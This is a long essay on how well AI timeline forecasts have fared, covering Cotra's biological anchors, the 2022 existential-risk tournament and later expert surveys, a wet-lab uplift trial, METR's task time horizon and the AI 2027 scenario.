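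The true rate of algorithmic progress is still unknown. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates it at about 4.5-fold a year, or perhaps 6.3-fold if new algorithms help more at larger scales, though its author is highly uncertain about that adjustment. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's data, the medium-horizon requirement would come within reach in about 2036 at the lowest estimate and in 2027 at the highest.

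### Was the requirement the hard part?

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had been too kind to Cotra's forecast. One critic argued that estimating how much computation AI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. On this view, she deserves little credit for extending the trends in price and spending, and a model that works only after someone replaces the anchors doesn't count as a success for biological anchors.

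The critic's main example is the evolution anchor. Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by about 10²⁵ FLOP a second for all the animals alive at a given time, treating the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. The critic thinks the computation inside worms obviously has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that produces this estimate shouldn't be trusted for the other anchors. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the result barely changes if you keep only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. But even if two poor estimates cancel out, that isn't evidence that the middle one is right.

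Rough estimates often work because moderate errors partly offset each other. If you multiply five numbers that are each off by a factor of about two, the product will typically be off by a factor of four or five. This doesn't help if one of the numbers could be off by a factor of a million.

How much such an error matters depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose it starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows at a constant rate without limit.

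| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the slower rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years, while switching to the faster rate moves the medium-horizon date by about ten. To have the same effect, Cotra would have had to overestimate the requirement nearly 200,000-fold. This supports Alexander's view that the growth rate mattered more. But an error of 200,000-fold is well within a distribution that spans 20 orders of magnitude, so the critic could still turn out to be right. (The later dates in the right-hand column also need spending to keep growing at a pace that companies may not be able to afford.)

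Nobody has trained a transformative system, so neither the critic nor Alexander can yet know whether the requirement was about right. Alexander thinks AI's progress so far fits the anchors nicely, but he partly relies on how far AI seems to have left to go.

He also thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse how long a task takes people with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a system has to run before it gets feedback in training. A system that learns from short examples may still be able to do long tasks. Also, at 10.7-fold growth, the largest training runs of 2026 would use only about one-seventieth of that anchor's median compute.

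Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether the new method that Yudkowsky expected has arrived. Since 2024, AI companies have improved their systems by letting them do much more computation while answering a question. Alexander sees this as a kink in a fairly smooth trend. The critic sees it as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 seems to have used only a few times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader replied that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody had said beforehand how big a change would count.

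### What would count as success

Judged by its inputs, Cotra's forecast did well on the price of computation and on spending, but badly on algorithmic progress. Its estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires can't be scored yet. These results are useful to anyone who wants to build a better model, but they wouldn't have helped someone in 2020 who used only the final date.

The median is harder to judge than Alexander's review suggests. He calls a median in the 2050s implausible because most current forecasts are earlier, but those forecasts could be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gives 2050, though under a different definition. Crox's corrected date of 2030 is also a forecast, and its agreement with current opinion doesn't show that it is right.

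A fairer test is how much probability Cotra gave to what actually happens. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, it will fall between the years by which she gave it a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving, which would be a respectable result. If it arrives by 2031, she will have given that outcome only a 10% chance. That would count against her, but a single surprise of that size wouldn't prove that her method was bad.

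Nearly all of the width of Cotra's distribution came from uncertainty about the compute requirement, while she gave the growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued two years later that this made the model overconfident. A commenter had already suggested in 2020 that algorithmic progress should have a broad distribution, and Cotra agreed that this was one of the most important improvements. Without that change, her sensitivity analysis put the earliest plausible median at 2040, later than many forecasters' medians today.

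The forecast also looks better when compared with surveys from the same period. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 gave medians of about 2060 for machines that could do every task, roughly ten years later than Cotra's median. If AI arrives before both dates, her forecast will have been closer than theirs. Yudkowsky will have been closer still, but a half-serious bet and an essay with few dates are hard to compare with a full probability distribution.

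In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of letting its long timelines control its funding. The commenter who defended the method agrees that the organisation's median in 2020 was about 30 years away, but doubts that this changed its grants for technical research much, because people mostly want to prepare for early arrival, when their work would make the most difference. If he is right, the most important number for funding in the 2020 forecast was the 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which Cotra more than doubled within two years.

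## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress and extinction risk

Cotra's forecast depended heavily on weights she chose. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI and other dangers to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. All gave numerical probabilities, and events have since settled some of the questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

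The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of either experts or superforecasters. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's summary of its arguments. The institute offered prizes for good explanations as well as accuracy, because it wanted to find out whether people who disagreed about extinction could persuade each other.

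Accuracy is hard to reward when a question is about 2100. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and closer predictions earned better scores.

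*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this method by randomly assigning some forecasters to it and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But the test had to use questions that would be answered soon, so it doesn't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
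|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction by AI included a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The answers to the AGI questions depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Only five AI experts answered these questions, so the right-hand column is weak evidence of what the field believed.

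The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

### Why the groups stayed apart

Different AI timelines explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants in a survey to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% (from AI alone) to 1% (from any cause), and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before.

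The teams' summaries give some other reasons. Sceptics argued that an AI would find it extremely difficult to kill people in remote places, and would have little reason to try. Some also cited Kurzweil's failed predictions and the AI field's long history of optimistic forecasts. One participant recalled that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

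Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of being proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

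Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). A commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusually open to the idea that it might happen.

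Participants who predicted other people's forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if the skill carried over to real events decades away. But the superforecasters outperformed the experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. Both groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

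### The near-term score

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
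|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave the olympiad result nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because a single mistake about how quickly AI was improving would lead a group to underestimate all four. They therefore favour the experts by less than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give.

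The experts' lead on AI didn't extend to the other subjects. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure and 60 times the actual amount. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI scores may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject.

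Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat either a forecast of "no change" or a simple continuation of the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend. These baselines did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the results are disappointing for the hope that careful judgment would improve on the simple methods that did well in the back-tests.

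An earlier Metaculus tournament, with questions about events up to about two years away, also gives little reason for shifting AI forecasts in general up or down. Open Philanthropy found that the site's forecasts narrowly beat chance and showed no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress.

The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would indicate whose views on extinction to trust. But the correlations between near-term accuracy and extinction forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. One reason may be that the most and least worried participants largely agreed about the next few years, so near-term outcomes could do little to show whose long-term views were right.

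Forecasters with good records can still disagree. Samotsvety, a group with strong results and a particular interest in AI, has been much more worried about AI than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* suggested that Samotsvety's members may have more technical knowledge and have spent longer on the subject. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that both groups earned their reputations by forecasting near-term current events, a skill that may not carry over to radically new events far in the future.

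### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The panel's median forecast was that most panellists would agree in 2050 that AGI existed, assuming that they would do so before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

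We can roughly remove the assumption by multiplying each of the panel's conditional probabilities by 0.8.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall median therefore falls somewhere around 2057. This is only approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

The same survey asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to the level that includes agriculture and 11% to the highest level, which includes the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture, while the table implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. The gap may partly reflect the use of averages for the first figure and medians for the second, but experts may also think that AI could transform the world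 before it can do every office job well. The panel's date for AGI is therefore not necessarily its date for transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it.

Superforecasters used to give later dates for AGI than experts did, but those on the panel give a median of 2047, three years before the experts' median. Their answers imply at least a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, about double what superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, though the definitions and some of the people differ.

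AI progress has already been faster than some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

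The forecasting error is smaller than it looks because, as a reader noted, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts had expected about two. The previous leading models had solved one problem each, but three different ones between them. Still, a forecast for five years ahead came true almost at once, and a good forecaster would have allowed for how easily a few more correct answers could change the score.

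In April 2026 the panel also forecast METR's task time horizon at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

AI has made rapid progress at forecasting too. In February 2026 the institute reported when superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the report's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test. A year earlier de Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political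 questions.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, finds a similar change on Metaculus. Professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. AI may therefore make forecasts much cheaper, but it doesn't solve the problem with long-range forecasts, because these tests measure the same short-range skill that did not settle the tournament's dispute about extinction.

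### Movements on Metaculus

Metaculus has forecasting questions about two levels of AI. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a short list of tests, including a school exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" has to do much more, including assembling a complicated model car with a robot.

*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the median dates as of February 2026 as February 2028 for the weaker system and July 2033 for the stronger one. By late July, Metaculus's own question list showed that the first date had moved six months later, to August 2028, and the second nine months earlier, to October 2032.

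The expected wait for the weaker system stayed at about two years throughout. Disappointing AI progress could explain this, but so could a constant chance of arrival, which would also keep the median equally far away. The date also depends on whether anyone runs those particular tests on one system. The stronger system's date is more relevant to transformative AI, and it moved in the opposite direction, which is a reason not to describe Metaculus forecasters as simply becoming more or less confident about AI.

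### Too much expected in the laboratory

Forecasters have also made the opposite error. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models could help beginners with laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The participants had eight weeks and minimal instructions to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

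Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report how accurate the predictions were in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
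| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of everyone | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

If the groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with both the internet and language models. So few successes can't rule out a small benefit from the models, but they are strong evidence against the median forecast. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, while the forecast rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes.

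Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, which reverses the order on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, and only 17 virologists took part, so it would be unwise to conclude that generalists are better at forecasting the risks of AI and specialists at forecasting its progress.

The results only slightly changed respondents' estimates of the chance that human action would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which language models made success five times as likely, the median rose to 0.7%.

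This reaction seems sensible after one experiment with mid-2025 models, since newer models might help more. But someone who had responded to the olympiad by raising every forecast about AI would have done even worse here. Unlike the olympiad, which tested a model by itself, the trial tested beginners doing hands-on work while consulting a model, so the result also depended on their skill and on whether they used the advice well.

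### Can a probability of extinction guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on extinction probabilities such as 0.38% or 3%. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but human extinction by AI has no reference class. Scientists can use a tested theory to calculate the chance that an asteroid whose path they know will hit Earth, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The extinction probabilities therefore rest on forecasters' subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like knowledge.

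Narayanan objects to using estimates that nobody can check. He evidently doesn't object to asking experts for forecasts in general, since he co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If there were a hundred independent chances for an extinction to occur, and the experts' 3% were right for each, we would see no extinctions only about 5% of the time. At 0.38%, we would see none about 68% of the time. A hundred such cases would help to tell the two estimates apart, but we have only one, and nobody would survive an extinction to score the forecasts.

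Two forecasters from the firm GeoVane had made similar complaints about the 2022 tournament in the newsletter Predictions. They thought its long-range figures read more like opinion polls than forecasts. They doubted that predicting other people's views was an adequate substitute for predicting events, and wanted the field to concentrate on short-range questions.

The wording of a question can also have a very large effect. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their median was 5% when they answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two formats also came with different examples. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, since they have more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but the main tournament didn't test it, and its background material listed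 several earlier estimates of 5%.

People who defend these estimates reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that every decision implies some probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and the government values each life at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. It makes this assumption even if it never states a probability, and an unstated assumption is harder to challenge.

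The argument works well for cheap precautions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The $10 billion rule would easily be worth its cost at either figure. But a $5 trillion rule would be worth its cost only if the chance were at least 6.25%, so the decision would depend on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The one-tenth reduction in risk is also a guess, and probably no easier to estimate.

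The two conditional figures, 2% and 10%, can't simply be averaged using the answers from the panel's earlier survey as weights. That survey asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario, and the institute corrected its report after first presenting the answers as probabilities that the scenarios would happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also points out that the survey's slow scenario already assumed some progress that people dispute, such as in household robots.

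Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the low-burden rule without accepting the estimates, because they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. They object mainly to burdensome restrictions that the government can justify only with a disputed risk estimate. They argue that, in a democracy, people subject to such restrictions deserve reasons they can examine.

The tournament's estimates are too fragile to justify a policy that makes sense if the risk is 3% but not if it is 0.38%. Yet although superforecasters and experts disagreed eightfold about the danger, both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide extra money or researchers among the various risks.

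Smaller disasters may provide evidence sooner. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. Forecasters could be scored on these events, but an AI error that shut down a power grid and killed 60 people would be weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

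## The task-length trend and the AI 2027 scenario

Many short AI timelines now rest on METR's task time horizon, and so does much of AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The time horizon rose much faster in 2026 than the expert panel had expected.

### How METR measures task length

METR hires experienced professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by those who finish it (the geometric mean), though METR has to estimate the length of some tasks. An AI agent then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks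 get longer. One way to write such a curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* is how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/*β*), which was about five for the best system METR had tested by spring 2026.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish a task several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success can vary from one 12-hour task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

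METR thinks its task lengths are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a project than someone who works on it every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

### How fast the horizon doubles

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
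|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates mostly fall in between, at around four months. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that the faster growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that companies couldn't keep scaling this up so quickly once it used a sizable share of their computing power. The slowdown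 hadn't appeared by November 2026, if a second-hand report is right. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks rather than the systems. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and over three and a half hours in the January table. In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays an extrapolated date by only one month if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or two months if it doubles every 196.

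The noise in each measurement is a much bigger problem. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress even at the faster rate. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show its limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

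### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose we want to know when AI will be able to do a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. We start in mid-April 2026, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. For the 50% horizon to grow from 16 hours to 167, it must double log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, times. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait.

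| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | February 2028 | June 2027 | February 2027 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | May 2029 | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | 11.2 | April 2032 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the measurement. The four-minute figure comes from extending the curve through the other two points, so the last row is only a rough guide.

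Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 7 to 15 months. The relevant row depends on how easily someone can check the work. A programmer can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes the tests, so even a 50% success rate may be useful. Someone who can't tell a good result from a bad one needs a much higher rate.

The dates span more than five years, even though they all assume that the trend continues. The error formula for short series would widen the range further, since the 89-day figure is based on only about two years of data.

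### Test tasks and real research

None of these is a date for transformative AI. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing about when it will arrive from METR's results, because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small and biased. A computer can score every task, the agent doesn't have to work with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR agrees that real jobs are messier and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. But it has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different levels. "Almost nothing" therefore seems too strong, at least for the rate of growth.

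OpenAI's data on its own research allow a rough comparison. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's kind of curve, the 50% horizon rose from just under an hour to about 2.4 hours. This is far below METR's figures, but it still doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17, which fits Naam's complaint that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success has grown far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. The calculation uses only four numbers, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, it suggests that both sides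 are partly right, because agents are quickly getting better at completing real research tasks but only slowly becoming reliable.

METR itself has started to test less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal, the best systems could now do tasks that take a person about a working week. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI will need this sort of judgment to take over AI research, and the time horizon mostly doesn't measure it.

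### How AI 2027 got its date

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, the group he founded. They used METR's trend to estimate when an AI company could replace its programmers with AI. This took three choices:

- how quickly the 80% horizon doubles now;
- whether each doubling takes as long as the last or gets shorter;
- how long the horizon has to be before AI can replace the programmers.

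In the scenario this happens in March 2027. AI then speeds up the research that improves AI, which leads to superintelligence within the year.

In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal criticized the second choice. AI 2027's model gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so AI reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date.

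The next table shows how long it would take to reach a working year (2,000 hours) from two very different starting points.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 37 months | 25 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

On the accelerating curve, a system that can do only one-second tasks today would be able to do year-long tasks in three years. Starting with a horizon 11,000 times longer brings that date forward by only 11 months. Much of titotal's complaint was that the early date came from the assumed shape of the curve more than from METR's measurements.

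There is a decent argument for some acceleration. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one without learning many new skills, so the later doublings may be easier for AI too. But we can't infer from this when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date.

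Early results also fell short of the accelerating curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that AI 2027's curve reached four hours by the end of that year and doubted that any model would get there in time. None did, and by spring 2026 the best figure was still only 3.1 hours.

The authors corrected errors in the model but still thought that the trend might accelerate. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog later described a graph that labelled the original curve "erroneous". Lifland had never fully trusted the model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. His own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace programmers,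 or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He had reasons for the change, but it was a judgment that did not necessarily follow from METR's data.

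### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 contains many specific predictions, so people can check it as events unfold. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how far each measured quantity had moved with how far they had expected it to move. A score of 100% means reality is keeping pace with the scenario.

They estimated that overall progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, though the figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within categories first gave a pace between 58% and 66%, while the mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities.

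In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up, because the August review dropped some of the old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

AI 2027 predicted that AI would automate coding about 21 months after publication. Its authors calculate a new date by stretching the scenario to match the slower pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, automation would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, which gives December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, which gives August 2027. Even at 65%, the forecast would miss by less than a year because it covered such a short period. A 30-year forecast with the same error in pace would miss by about 16 years.

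Lifland and Kokotajlo's verdicts on the story itself are mixed. They think AI 2027 was right that coding agents would become much more useful but remain unreliable. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most two months. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which hasn't happened. Some of the correct statements were easy to get right. For example, they admit that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

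The grading is unusually open, but the authors chose the measures and weights themselves. They may not have been lenient, and they think one part of the grade was arguably too harsh. They had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers at the start of 2025, before a METR study found that it slowed some of them down, so real progress during the year earned a poor score.

### Behind on one measure, ahead on another

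In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They also moved their forecast for AI able to replace a company's researchers to 2027. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

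But on task length, the scenario is far ahead of reality. At AI 2027's speed, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's figure in the spring was 3.1 hours, which would grow to only about 12 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every four months. If both measurements are right, AI has boosted research as much as AI 2027 predicted while handling tasks about a tenth as long. The time horizon would then be a poor guide to when AI can automate research, even though AI 2027 used it for that purpose.

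The estimate of AI's contribution may instead be too high. METR said its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that the estimate could be too low if further automation speeds up progress.

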